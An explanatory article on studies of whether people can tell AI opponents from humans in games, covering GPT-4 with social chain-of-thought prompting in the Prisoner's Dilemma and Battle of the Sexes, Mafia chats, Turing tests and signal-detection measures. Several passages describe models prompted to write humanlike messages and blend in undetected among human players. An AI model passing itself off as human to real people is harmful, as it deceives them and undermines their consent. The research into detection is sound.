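# Can players tell AI opponents from humans in social games when the models use social reasoning prompts?

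## Which games and which kinds of prompt are involved?

To test whether people can recognise an AI opponent, researchers often have them play a short game against someone they cannot see and then ask who they think it was. In one such experiment, a volunteer plays ten rounds of a game in a web browser. In each round, the volunteer has 20 seconds to pick one of two options. The opponent picks without seeing the volunteer's choice, and then both learn what the other chose and how many points each earned. They exchange no messages. After the tenth round, the volunteer says whether they think the other player was a human or an artificial agent, then plays ten rounds of a different game and answers again.

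Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), ran this procedure with 195 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Participants had to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting, and they earned £3 plus a bonus of up to £2 that rose with their points. The researchers told them that an opponent could be another person or an artificial agent, but every opponent was GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text that continues the text it is given, called the prompt. One group played against the base model, whose prompt contained only the rules and history of the game. The other group played against GPT-4 with an added step that made it predict the participant's next move before choosing its own, which Akata and colleagues call social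 chain-of-thought (SCoT).

### Two games for two players

Both games are 2×2 games, in which two players each choose between two options. Each of the four possible outcomes gives both players a fixed number of points, which may differ between them. In a repeated game, the same two players play many rounds and can react to earlier ones. Here they also knew all the payoffs and the number of rounds in advance.

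The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game about trust. Each player can cooperate or defect, and these are the points (yours first, the other player's second):

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| You defect | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 10 points and cooperating earns 8. If the other player defects, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more in either case, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. But if both players reason this way and defect, each earns 5 points instead of the 8 they would have earned had both cooperated. Over ten rounds, each would earn 50 points instead of 80.

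Repeating a game can encourage cooperation because a player can punish a defection in the next round. In theory, this threat fails when players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round of a ten-round game, so a purely selfish player defects there. Round nine then has no future cooperation to protect, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real pairs often cooperate anyway, and more cooperative strategies are also possible in theory when players do not know how long the game will last. An opponent who defects in all ten rounds may therefore be a machine or a person who has worked through this reasoning.

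The other game carries the old-fashioned name Battle of the Sexes. In the traditional story a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. It is a coordination game, meaning that both players gain by making matching choices:

| | Other player picks football | Other player picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| You pick football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| You pick ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

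Neither option is best regardless of what the other player does. Going to football together and going to the ballet together are both stable, since neither player gains by switching alone, but the players disagree about which is better. If one player always gets their way, the totals after ten rounds are 100 and 70 points. If both players choose at random, each with the odds that leave the other indifferent between the two options, they match less than half the time and can expect about 41 points each. Taking turns gives each player 85 points. It is the only one of these patterns in which the players always coordinate and score equally, and neither gains by breaking it, because a mismatch earns nothing.

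Andalman and Kemp (2004), in *Alternation in the repeated Battle of the Sexes*, compare the game to a carpool in which two people must agree each day on whose car to take. Taking turns comes easily to mind there, but in the laboratory it is common and far from universal. Arifovic and Ledyard (2018), in *Learning to Alternate*, had 20 pairs play a Battle of the Sexes for 40 rounds. By the end, 40% of the pairs were alternating, 30% had settled on one player's favourite, and 30% fitted neither pattern. When players could see only their own payoffs, and those payoffs were unequal, only one pair out of 20 took turns.

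Their records also show how alternation starts. Typically one player alternates from the first round, as if already planning to, and the other notices after a few rounds and joins in. The pairs who ended up alternating settled into the pattern around round eight on average. These figures do not carry over exactly, because the points were different from those above and players could choose any number between 0 and 1 instead of one of two options. They are still a reason for caution about a ten-round game, because many human pairs would have barely begun to take turns when it ended.

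How much players can see of each other also matters. *The Coordination Gap* (2026), a paper on how to measure turn-taking, describes an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone with a relative of this game, the Battle of the Exes, in which two players score only if they avoid each other. Turn-taking emerged much more often when players could watch each other move towards their destinations than when both committed to a choice at the same moment, and some pairs who could see each other move came close to perfect alternation. Participants in the GPT-4 experiment had only the history of earlier rounds to go on.

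### How a language model plays

An LLM plays through text, so a program has to describe the game in words and convert the model's reply into a move. Akata and colleagues did this in three steps.

The researchers wrote the payoff table out as sentences, one for each of the four outcomes. A sentence might state that if you choose Option J and the other player also chooses Option J, you win 10 points and the other player wins 7. The options had the neutral names F and J because a word like "defect" or "football" could lead the model to draw on associations with the word instead of the points. The program combined these rules with a record of the rounds so far and asked the model to choose J or F. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the program took whichever of the two letters had the higher probability as the model's answer. After each round, the program added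 both choices and both scores to the record and sent the longer text back to the model.

In this setup, GPT-4 has no memory between rounds, so all the information it can use about the opponent is in the prompt. The researchers also cleared the record between the two games, so a participant's play in one could not affect the model's play in the other. Participants received the same rules and history as the model, but on a screen with visual cues and shorter text.

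Small changes of wording can affect an LLM's answers, so Akata and colleagues repeated their simulated games with other letters, with dollars or coins in place of points, and with cover stories such as a cooking competition. GPT-4 kept the same habits in the two games. Several smaller open models made legal moves without responding to the game itself. They chose whichever option the prompt listed first more than 95% of the time, and the researchers left them out of the main experiments.

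### Group games with hidden roles

Other studies use social deduction games, in which some players hide their role and the rest try to identify them by talking and voting. The best-known is Mafia, also called Werewolf. In *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025), groups of 7 to 12 players, including one LLM, played it in an online chat room.

Each player secretly receives a role, either mafia or bystander. Groups of up to ten players have two mafia members, and larger groups have three. Mafia members know everyone's role, while bystanders know only their own. During the day phase, all players discuss who might belong to the mafia and vote one player out. During the night phase, the mafia members confer and pick a bystander to eliminate, and the others learn who it was when the next day begins. The bystanders win if they vote out every mafia member, and the mafia wins once it outnumbers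 the bystanders.

An LLM needs a more elaborate setup here than in a 2×2 game, because a chat has no fixed turns and a player who never speaks, or never stops, attracts suspicion. Eckhaus and colleagues therefore repeatedly showed their model the state of the chat and asked whether to send a message now or wait. They prompted it for the message itself only if it chose to send one. The program then delayed the message for as long as a person might need to type it.

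Players of a game like Mafia can try to identify the mafia members posing as bystanders or the AI player. They vote each day on who they think belongs to the mafia, and the rules don't reward them for identifying the AI. Eckhaus and colleagues told everyone beforehand that one player was an AI, without saying which, and asked them to guess after the game.

Whether a player is an AI and whether that player is lying about their role are separate questions. The only AI player may be a bystander who is honest about its role, while a human player may be a mafia member who lies about theirs. If the group votes out the LLM because its messages sound odd, the players may have recognised a program, or they may have mistaken stiff writing for a sign of guilt. A vote against the AI player is thus weak evidence that anyone identified it as an AI, and an AI player that survives to the end has not necessarily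 passed for human.

### Changing how the model behaves

Three kinds of intervention appear in this research, and they act on different things.

A social reasoning prompt instructs the model to consider the other player before acting. SCoT, for example, has the model predict the other player's next move. Such prompts don't tell the model to seem human, so if people find these opponents more human, that impression must come from the moves.

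A human-style prompt changes how the model comes across in writing. Eckhaus and colleagues instructed their model to write short, casual messages that matched the recent style of the chat, to leave out commas and other punctuation, and never to repeat itself. A persona prompt also assigns the model a particular human character with its own way of writing. The Mafia prompt was partly a persona prompt, since it gave the model a name and an outgoing personality that did not want everyone's attention, although it also called the model a bot. Instructions about slang and punctuation don't apply in a wordless game of F and J.

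Reasoning training changes the model itself. It grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks an LLM to write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers have since trained models to do this without being asked, and Akata and colleagues note that some LLMs now do it by default. A researcher can compare the same model with and without a prompt, as the GPT-4 experiment did, but can't remove training by deleting a line of text. Training also blurs the comparison, because a model that reasons before every answer may already be reasoning about its opponent without a prompt to do so. The base GPT-4 in this experiment had to reply with one letter, so it had no room to write out any reasoning. Its results are therefore an uncertain guide to systems that reason before each move.

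### Consent, data and fairness

Whether players can tell matters most immediately for consent. People who agree to play with a stranger may feel differently about playing with a program, and they cannot object if they do not notice it. Eckhaus and colleagues told players that an AI was present and concealed only its name. Akata and colleagues suggested that the opponent might be human when it was not, and corrected this in a debriefing after the study, which players outside a laboratory may not get.

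The question also matters to researchers, because much of what behavioural scientists know about cooperation now comes from strangers who play these games online. The data from such a study can be little more than each participant's choices. If an LLM's choices look human to the other player, the researcher may have no better way of spotting it afterwards. Results about how people cooperate would then partly describe how LLMs cooperate.

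AI opponents raise a question of fairness when players have a stake in the outcome. In the Battle of the Sexes, a participant's bonus depends on whether the opponent takes turns, and the participant may choose differently against a person than against a program. In Mafia, the bystanders win or lose as a team, so an AI player affects the result for its whole team, including those who believed they were playing with people.

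## How do studies measure whether players can tell?

Researchers test whether players can tell an AI from a person in five main ways. Some make every opponent an AI and ask players to guess after each game, while others ask the same question with a mix of human and AI opponents. In a third design, a judge interacts with a human and an AI at once and picks out the human. In a fourth, a group votes on which of its members is an AI. In the fifth, researchers ask nothing and count how often players accuse someone of being a bot. A result such as "60% took the AI for a human" means different things in different designs. If players judged one opponent at a time, they may still be fairly good at telling AIs from people. If a judge had to choose between the two, the AI usually seemed more human than the person did.

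### Games in which every opponent is an AI

Akata and colleagues used this design, randomly assigning participants to play with either the base model or the version with SCoT. The prompt is therefore the likely cause of any clear gap between the two groups' human-judgement rates (the share of players who say their opponent was human). The design is also practical because participants don't have to wait for each other to come online.

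The share of players who call an AI human doesn't show how often the same players would call a real person human. Suppose, with invented figures, that players call AIs human 50% of the time. If they would call real people human 85% of the time, they can often tell the two apart. If they would call real people human 50% of the time as well, they can't tell them apart. If they would call real people human only 30% of the time, they judge AIs to be human more often than real people. An experiment with only AI opponents can't distinguish these cases. Measuring the share of correct answers doesn't help either, because a player who always answers "AI" would be right every time without having noticed anything.

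Researchers who haven't measured how often players recognise real humans as human can't take that figure from another study, because it varies a lot. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that participants called real humans human 67% of the time after a five-minute text chat. The figure was 84% in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), where pairs described pictures to each other. It was about 56% among the online teammates in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), partly because participants could also answer "Not sure".

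### Adding human opponents

The solution is to have some participants play against people. The largest example is *Human or Not?* (2023), an online game in which users chatted briefly with a stranger and then voted on whether it was a person or a bot. In its first month, more than 1.5 million people had over 10 million conversations, some with other users and some with AIs. Human opponents are harder to use in laboratory games. Jones and colleagues recruited 168 students for their first experiment and lost 59 before the end, some because one member of a pair had disconnected.

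With both kinds of opponent, researchers can compare two human-judgement rates. H is the rate at which players call humans human, and F is the rate at which they call AIs human. Good discrimination shows up as a gap between H and F, whereas a general tendency to say "human" raises them both. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception, gives a separate number for each:

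d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

One way to understand the formulas is to imagine that every opponent leaves an impression of humanness that can be placed on a numerical scale. Impressions of humans form one bell curve, and impressions of AIs form another of the same width. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. A player says "human" whenever an impression lies above some threshold, and c is the distance of that threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means the threshold is below the midpoint, so the player tends to say "human". Some researchers treat "AI" as the target answer, which reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′.

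In the picture-description game, for example, some participants had a human partner and others had GPT-5. GPT-5 received either the same instructions as the human players (the default AI) or additional instructions to write as people do in this game (the humanlike AI). Participants judged their partner to be human 84% of the time when it was a human, 12% when it was the default AI and 59% when it was the humanlike AI. Since z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.12) is −1.18, d′ for the default AI is about 2.2. For the humanlike AI, z(0.59) is 0.23, so d′ is about 0.8.

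The bias c is close to zero (0.1) for the default AI and −0.6 for the humanlike one. The humanlike AI left impressions closer to those of a person, which raised the midpoint between the AI and human impressions, so a threshold that had been near the midpoint was now well below it. The lower c doesn't mean that people became more trusting when they met the humanlike AI, because both calculations take H from the same human partners.

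If a player meets humans and AIs equally often, the share of correct guesses is the average of H and 1 − F. That gives 86% with the default AI and 62.5% with the humanlike one. Accuracy is easier to grasp than d′, but it depends on the player's threshold. A player with the same d′ of 0.8 and no bias toward either answer would be right about 65% of the time. *Perception of Arm Position in Three-Dimensional Space*, a study in which people judged whether two stimuli were the same or different, therefore relies mainly on d′ and reports accuracy only for comparison.

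An AI's score also has to be read alongside how often people judge real humans to be human. GPT-4 passed for human 54% of the time in the five-minute chats, and the humanlike AI in the picture game did so 59% of the time. Participants in the picture game were still better at telling AI from humans, because they recognized real humans more often than people in the chats did, where d′ was only about 0.3.

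### When AIs are rare

Equal numbers of humans and AIs are convenient in an experiment, but few real games have them. Suppose only one opponent in ten is an AI and players judge as they did in the picture game. Among 1,000 opponents, 900 are humans and 100 are humanlike AIs. Players wrongly accuse 16% of the humans (144 people) of being AIs and rightly accuse 41 of the AIs, so only about 22% of their 185 accusations are right.

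| | Default AI | Humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|
| Players call it human (F) | 12% | 59% |
| Players call a person human (H) | 84% | 84% |
| Discrimination d′ | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Bias c | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Correct guesses, half of opponents AIs | 86% | 62.5% |
| Correct accusations, half of opponents AIs | 85% | 72% |
| Correct accusations, one opponent in ten an AI | 38% | 22% |

Players are no worse at telling humans from AIs in the bottom row than in the row above it, but there are more humans to accuse by mistake. Even against the default AI, which few people take for a human, most accusations would wrongly target a human. In this setting, a player who called everyone human would be right 90% of the time, while the players who made the 185 accusations would be right about 80% of the time. Because a player can have high accuracy without ever catching an AI, anyone who wants to remove AIs from a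 real game should look at the accusations separately.

### Choosing between a human and an AI

Alan Turing proposed what became the Turing test in 1950. In its three-party form, a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used this form. *The Turing Game* (Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) used a game of the same name, in which two humans and an AI share a chat. Each human tries to identify the other while the AI tries to blend in.

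Studies can also test this without conversation. In the protocol from *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), judges decide which of two players is the AI, using 30 segments of recorded play. The segments leave out openings because players follow memorised theory there, so their moves give little sign of whether a human or an AI chose them.

A judge who must pick one of two can't answer "human" to both, so a general tendency to see humans everywhere no longer affects the result. The share of correct choices follows from d′:

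share correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The judge picks whichever partner seems more human, and the human's impression is higher by d′ on average. Each impression has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation of √2. The probability that the judge picks the human is therefore Φ(d′/√2), which is about 71% for a d′ of 0.8 and about 94% for a d′ of 2.2. Equally perceptive judges score lower when they see one opponent at a time, because they can't compare the two directly.

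The formula can also give a negative d′. Suppose judges pick the AI as the human in 73% of their choices. They are then right 27% of the time, z(0.27) is −0.61, and multiplying by √2 gives a d′ of about −0.9. Judges who noticed no difference would be right half of the time and have a d′ of zero. Judges with a d′ of −0.9 do notice a difference but take it as a sign that the AI is the human, so reversing all their answers would make them right 73% of the time. When judges see one opponent at a time, d′ can be positive even if they call the AI human 73% of the time. If they also call 90% of real humans human, d′ is about 0.7.

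*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a negative score can come about. Judges, including LLMs, saw pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by an AI, and had to pick out either the human answer or the AI answer. When GPT-4 had to find the human answer, its d′ was −1.11. The AI answers in that set tended to be longer, and GPT-4 treated length as a sign of a human author. When it had to find the AI answer, it correctly treated length as a sign of AI, and its d′ was 0.79.

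These scores are not on the same scale as the others here because Zhao and colleagues did not divide the difference between the two z values by √2, the usual step when a judge chooses between two items. Dividing −1.11 by √2 gives about −0.8. Anyone comparing a d′ from a choice between two items with a d′ from single judgements should check for this step, since leaving it out makes the number about 40% larger in magnitude.

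Accuracy can also depend on whether the judge takes part or only watches. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave people transcripts of other people's Turing tests. These readers were less accurate than the judges who had asked the questions, and did worse than chance overall. They also judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human more often than the actual humans. Recordings are easy to use and many people can judge the same one, but results from readers or viewers may underestimate how well players can identify an opponent they can test.

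### Votes in a group

Many games already include a group vote, but what counts as a good result depends on the size of the group and how many of its members are AIs. In the Mafia games of Eckhaus and colleagues, one of the 7 to 12 players was an AI. A human guessing at random would find it 9% to 17% of the time, so being right 25% of the time would be a good result. In the game in *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), three to five middle-school students chat with an equal number of AI doubles and remove players by majority vote. A student who accuses another player at random is right 56% to 60% of the time.

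Even within one group, the odds of finding the AI by guessing at random depend on who is guessing. In a team of two humans and one AI, one of the arrangements Yan and colleagues used, an outsider has a one in three chance, while a human member has a one in two chance because they can rule themselves out.

Some measures give a fairly high score to a guesser who can't tell humans from AI. *Detecting AI Impostors* also had LLMs read the game transcripts and label each player human or AI. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of players labelled human who were human with the share of humans who were labelled human. A program that labels every player human scores 0.651, and many of the LLMs struggled to do clearly better.

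A vote also combines several opinions into one result. If five players choose between two suspects, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. But players who have talked during the game don't judge independently. One confident accuser can persuade the rest, so five votes for the same suspect may reflect only one player's observation. Researchers who want to know what each player can detect should ask everyone privately, before a vote or after the game.

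### Accusations that nobody asks for

Asking players whether an opponent was a human or an AI prompts them to consider a possibility they might not have thought of. Researchers can avoid this by searching game records for players who raise it themselves. Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate in private, would suit such a study. In 2022, Meta's AI Cicero came first in an online Diplomacy tournament against 21 human players. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), the players learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Researchers could search the players' tournament messages for any suspicions they voiced at the time.

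Counting how often players accuse an opponent of being an AI can understate suspicion, because players may keep quiet out of politeness or because the suspicion is useful. It can also overstate suspicion, since gamers call each other bots as an insult. Researchers also need to count how often players accuse real humans, because three accusations against an AI would mean little if the average human in the same tournament also received three.

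### What shifts the answers

The same player can give different answers about the same opponent, depending on how the experimenters set up the question.

The threshold depends, for example, on the odds that players expect. A player told that half of all opponents are AIs has good reason to put the threshold in the middle, while a player told that only a tenth are AIs should accuse less readily. With a d′ of 0.8, the second player would accuse fewer than one AI in a hundred if they wanted only to be right as often as possible. Their F would be close to 100%, although their ability to tell AIs from humans would be no worse. The participants who faced GPT-4 knew that their opponent could be an AI or a human, but had to estimate the odds themselves.

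Payment can have similar effects. The bonus in the GPT-4 experiment depended only on points in the games, so players lost no money by guessing carelessly about their opponent. Paying for every correct guess would encourage players to think harder, but also to guess whichever type of opponent is more likely. Paying only for AIs they catch would encourage them to call every opponent an AI. Either scheme could change F without making players better at telling AIs from humans, which is another reason to measure H under the same conditions.

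Warning players that an AI may be present changes what they look for. Yan and colleagues didn't mention AI teammates to participants until the questions at the end, and they note that people who expect an AI might judge differently. Jones and colleagues used the neutral word "partner" throughout. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) covers 24 later Diplomacy games in which the players knew that Cicero was among them and could identify it reliably, though not perfectly. Players in the 2022 tournament didn't know, so results from one setting don't carry over to the other.

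Playing for longer doesn't always help players much, even though it should give them more evidence. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) found that judges were only very slightly better at recognising humans in longer conversations, but it tested language models that are now several generations old. Evidence is more limited in games without words. An opponent who makes ten choices between two options can produce only 1,024 different sequences, and people and AIs may both produce many of them. Fifty rounds of describing pictures give players far more evidence.

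The wording of the question can affect how well judges do. Zhao and colleagues showed people pairs of answers, one from a human and one from an AI, and asked some people which was the human's and others which was the AI's. Both groups saw the same pairs, and identifying one answer also identifies the other. When the AI was GPT-5, d′ on the study's scale was 0.27 for people looking for the human and 0.77 for people looking for the AI, or about 55% and 65% correct for judges with no preference for either position.

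Finally, it matters how often the same person answers. Participants in the GPT-4 experiment guessed twice, after two games against the same version of the model, and a player who has just decided that one opponent was a machine may expect another. Two answers from one person therefore provide less evidence than answers from two people, and the analysis has to account for this. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by asking each of their 3,824 human judges for a single decision, but their design can't show whether people improve with practice. In the Diplomacy games with a known AI, players who had met Cicero before were better at spotting it than newcomers.

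If each person answers many times, a separate d′ can be calculated for each of them. With few answers, some rates will be exactly 0 or 1, which makes z infinite. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) deals with this by adding 0.5 to the number of answers of one kind and 1 to the total. A judge who recognises three AIs out of three then gets a rate of 3.5/4, or 87.5%, instead of 100%. This keeps z finite, but three answers still provide little information about a judge's ability.

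### Results that are "no different from chance"

Jones and colleagues report that players judged their humanlike AI to be human 59% of the time, which was not significantly different from what random guessing would produce (p = 0.90). The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if players were guessing. A high p-value does not by itself show that players couldn't tell, although Jones and colleagues write that people could not reliably tell.

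But their test checked only whether participants called the AI "AI" more than half of the time. They did so 41% of the time, so the test could not show that they could tell. The 50% benchmark is also wrong for people who lean towards answering "human". Players who couldn't tell the difference would have called the AI human about as often as they called humans human, which was 84% of the time. Participants called the AI human 59% of the time, and the difference between these two rates was statistically significant (p = 0.008) and gives the d′ of 0.8. On this evidence, the participants could tell to some extent, though not well enough to be right about any particular partner.

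Small samples also make the results uncertain. Only 39 participants played with the humanlike AI, and a result of 59% from 39 people is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 73%. Even if the human rate of 84% were exact, d′ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2. Small studies can also miss a real ability. If players in general recognise some AI 60% of the time, a study with 39 players would find a significant difference from 50% at most about one time in four. The other studies would report performance no different from chance, which would be weak evidence that players can't recognise the AI.

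A large sample can put an upper limit on how well players can tell, which is more informative than reporting that the result did not differ from chance. Yan and colleagues collected 1,572 judgements from 786 people and found a d′ of 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. The interval includes zero, so the participants may not have been able to tell at all. It also excludes values much above 0.26, and at 0.26 a player with no bias toward either answer would be right only about 55% of the time.

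Their data also show why raw accuracy can mislead. Excluding "Not sure" answers, participants were right 54% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing. But they would have been right 56% of the time by always answering "human", because more of the teammates were human.

Yan and colleagues also calculated a d′ for each person. The scores were close to zero on average, from which they infer that the sample contained no group of skilled detectors. This evidence is weaker than the overall result because each participant judged only two teammates. Someone with one human and one AI teammate can get both right, get both wrong or give the same answer twice, and it would take many more judgements to tell a skilled person from a lucky one.

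Even a precise d′ of zero applies only to the people who judged and the conditions they judged in. Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on the chat logs, and it picked out the AI in 95% of the teams with two humans and one AI, against 33% by chance. Human and AI messages differed in features such as how often a teammate used small grammatical words, but participants relied on impressions such as speed and fluency, which had little to do with who was human. Zhao and colleagues' model separated human from GPT-5 answers with about 93% accuracy, while human judges did only a little better than chance when they looked for the human. People who learned which signs to look for might do better with the same material.

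## How does a social reasoning prompt change the way a model plays?

Social chain-of-thought (SCoT) prompting adds one question to every round of a game, about what the other player will do next. Akata and colleagues developed it after finding that GPT-4 could correctly predict a partner's next move and still choose its own move as if it had made no prediction.

### Why GPT-4 failed to take turns

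SCoT prompting first appeared in a 2023 preprint in which Akata and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play simulated games. The May 2025 version in *Nature Human Behaviour* added Claude 2, Llama 2, the experiment with human participants and the name SCoT.

In the published simulations, five models played 144 different 2×2 games against each other and against copies of themselves, in 1,224 matches of ten rounds. GPT-4 did best overall, earning 85% of its highest possible total. It earned 99% in games where one outcome is best for both players and 87% in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, but only 80% in the family that contains the Battle of the Sexes. The other models also did worse when the best choice conflicted with their own preference.

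Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options in the Battle of the Sexes, starting with GPT-4's favourite. Many human pairs end up alternating like this. GPT-4 chose its favourite in all ten rounds, so it matched its partner in only half of them. When the researchers changed the points to make the other option more attractive, GPT-4 chose that one every time and still didn't alternate.

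GPT-4 could predict its partner's pattern but did not base its own choices on it. When the researchers gave it the same rules and history and asked for the partner's next move, its predictions were correct from round five on. When they presented the same history as a game between two strangers and asked it to predict one of them, its predictions were correct from round three on.

The gap may arise because the base model answers with a single letter, and its prompt doesn't connect that letter to a prediction of the other player's move. Akata and colleagues based their solution partly on training programmes for autistic children, which include questions about what other people might do and what would happen as a result. They also drew on evidence that LLMs do better on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs when they write out intermediate steps.

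### The added question

In each round, the program gives the base model the rules and history, then asks "Which Option do you choose", followed by the two letters. With SCoT, the program asks two questions, each after the same rules and history. The model first answers "Which option do you predict the other player will choose" with one of the two letters, then makes its own choice in light of that prediction.

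Suppose the partner has played J, F, J, F and J in the first five rounds, and J is the model's favourite. The model predicts that the partner will play F in round six. To choose well, it then only has to compare two payoffs from the rules, 0 points for J against F and 7 points for F against F. Without the prediction, it would have to detect the pattern, extend it and work out the best reply in a single answer.

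Neither question mentions taking turns or being fair, so any turn-taking that results comes from replying well to a partner who takes turns.

### Ten rounds with a partner who takes turns

Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 with SCoT began to alternate from round five. It matched its partner's choice in 80% of rounds and chose its own favourite in 70%. These figures fit one sequence exactly, in which GPT-4 picks its favourite in rounds one to five and then alternates with its partner. The table shows the points GPT-4 earns in each round.

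| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | GPT-4's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 35 |
| GPT-4 with SCoT | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 71 | 65 |
| Perfect turn-taking | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 85 | 85 |

SCoT raises GPT-4's total by 21 points and its partner's by 30. For the first half of the game, a partner would see the same stubborn opponent with or without the prompt. The first visible difference comes in round six, which may be why the preprint places the change in that round and the published version places it in round five.

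The published paper's results for other pairings show that SCoT makes GPT-4 adapt to its partner but doesn't make it take turns in general. Against a program that always chose its own favourite, base GPT-4 held out for its preferred option in four rounds of ten, while GPT-4 with SCoT gave way after one. The difference was larger when GPT-4 had the second player's points. The base model never gave way to a program that always picked the first player's favourite, so neither earned anything. With SCoT, it matched the program in every round and earned 70 points. When two copies of GPT-4 with SCoT played each other, they chose the first player's favourite in every round instead of taking turns, for totals of 100 and 70.

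GPT-4 did worse with SCoT in one pairing. When it was the second player and its partner alternated, the two matched in only 30% of rounds, compared with 50% for the base model. Copying the partner's previous move could explain this, because a copier is always one round behind a partner who alternates. Akata and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer every time, and all of these rates are multiples of 10%, so each probably comes from a single ten-round game. The simulations are therefore weak evidence that SCoT teaches GPT-4 to alternate, and they support that claim in only one of the two roles.

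### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is different

In the Battle of the Sexes, the best reply depends on what the partner does, so predicting the partner correctly helps a model score points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more in any single round whatever the partner does, so a model that always takes the best immediate reply will defect every time, even if it predicts well.

Base GPT-4 opened by cooperating and kept cooperating with partners that did the same, but after a partner defected once, it defected for the rest of the game. Akata and colleagues showed this by pairing it with a program that defected in round one and cooperated in the next nine. GPT-4 defected in all nine and finished with 90 points to the program's 10. If it had cooperated throughout, it would have earned 72 points and the program 82. Refusing to forgive therefore earned GPT-4 18 more points but lowered the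 pair's combined score by 54.

The researchers then told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. This information made GPT-4 less cooperative. It defected in all ten rounds, which is the most profitable plan against such a partner and earns 95 points.

When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes, the effect was the opposite, and GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round three. If it then cooperated to the end, both sides would have earned 74 points. In earlier experiments, people had also been more willing to forgive a defection when they knew that other players sometimes chose the wrong option by mistake. Unlike a request to predict the next move, this prompt gives GPT-4 an innocent explanation for the defection.

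GPT-4 also played the last round like any other, and it didn't respond to changes in how likely the game was to continue. Human players often cooperate more when they expect further rounds. Akata and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be unable to plan backwards from the end of a game. SCoT has the model predict only the next move, so it isn't clear that it would help with this.

### Other models against an opponent that adapts

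The simulations with GPT-4 used partners with fixed habits. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the same prompting idea on newer models against programs that respond to what the player does. Mentalization is the ability to work out what others believe and intend. The study includes 2,099 separate model runs and 251 human participants across two games.

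In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The reported payoffs correspond to 50 cents for working when the employer inspects or shirking when it doesn't, and nothing otherwise, so a player who tossed a coin every round would average 25 cents a round. The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked, accounted for what the employee would expect it to do, and added some randomness. Each game lasted 150 rounds.

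Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each played about 50 games with an ordinary prompt and 50 with SCoT. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, played 100 games with the ordinary prompt only. The 67 people in the human group earned points instead of cents.

| Player | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, SCoT | Correct replies, ordinary prompt | Correct replies, SCoT |
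|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | 28% | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | 37% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | 53% | not tested |
| Humans | about 27 | not applicable | 55% | not applicable |

All three models earned significantly more with SCoT. Only GPT-4.1 with SCoT and GPT-5 without it had payoffs that did not differ significantly from those of people.

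With SCoT, only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices significantly better than chance, so the prompt's benefit did not generally come from good predictions. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did significantly worse, even though its payoff rose by more than half. The models rank in the same order in the table, as expected if each always makes the best reply to its prediction, because it then wins exactly as often as it predicts correctly.

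Gemini gained from SCoT because it played so poorly with the ordinary prompt, which led models into habits that an adaptive employer could punish. With that prompt, DeepSeek worked in about 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5%. An employer that notices an employee never works has good reason to inspect, and since DeepSeek won only 36% of its rounds, the program playing the employer must have inspected in nearly two-thirds of them. With SCoT, the models varied their choices and became harder to exploit. Gemini worked in 23% of rounds, DeepSeek in 40% and GPT-4.1 in 47%.

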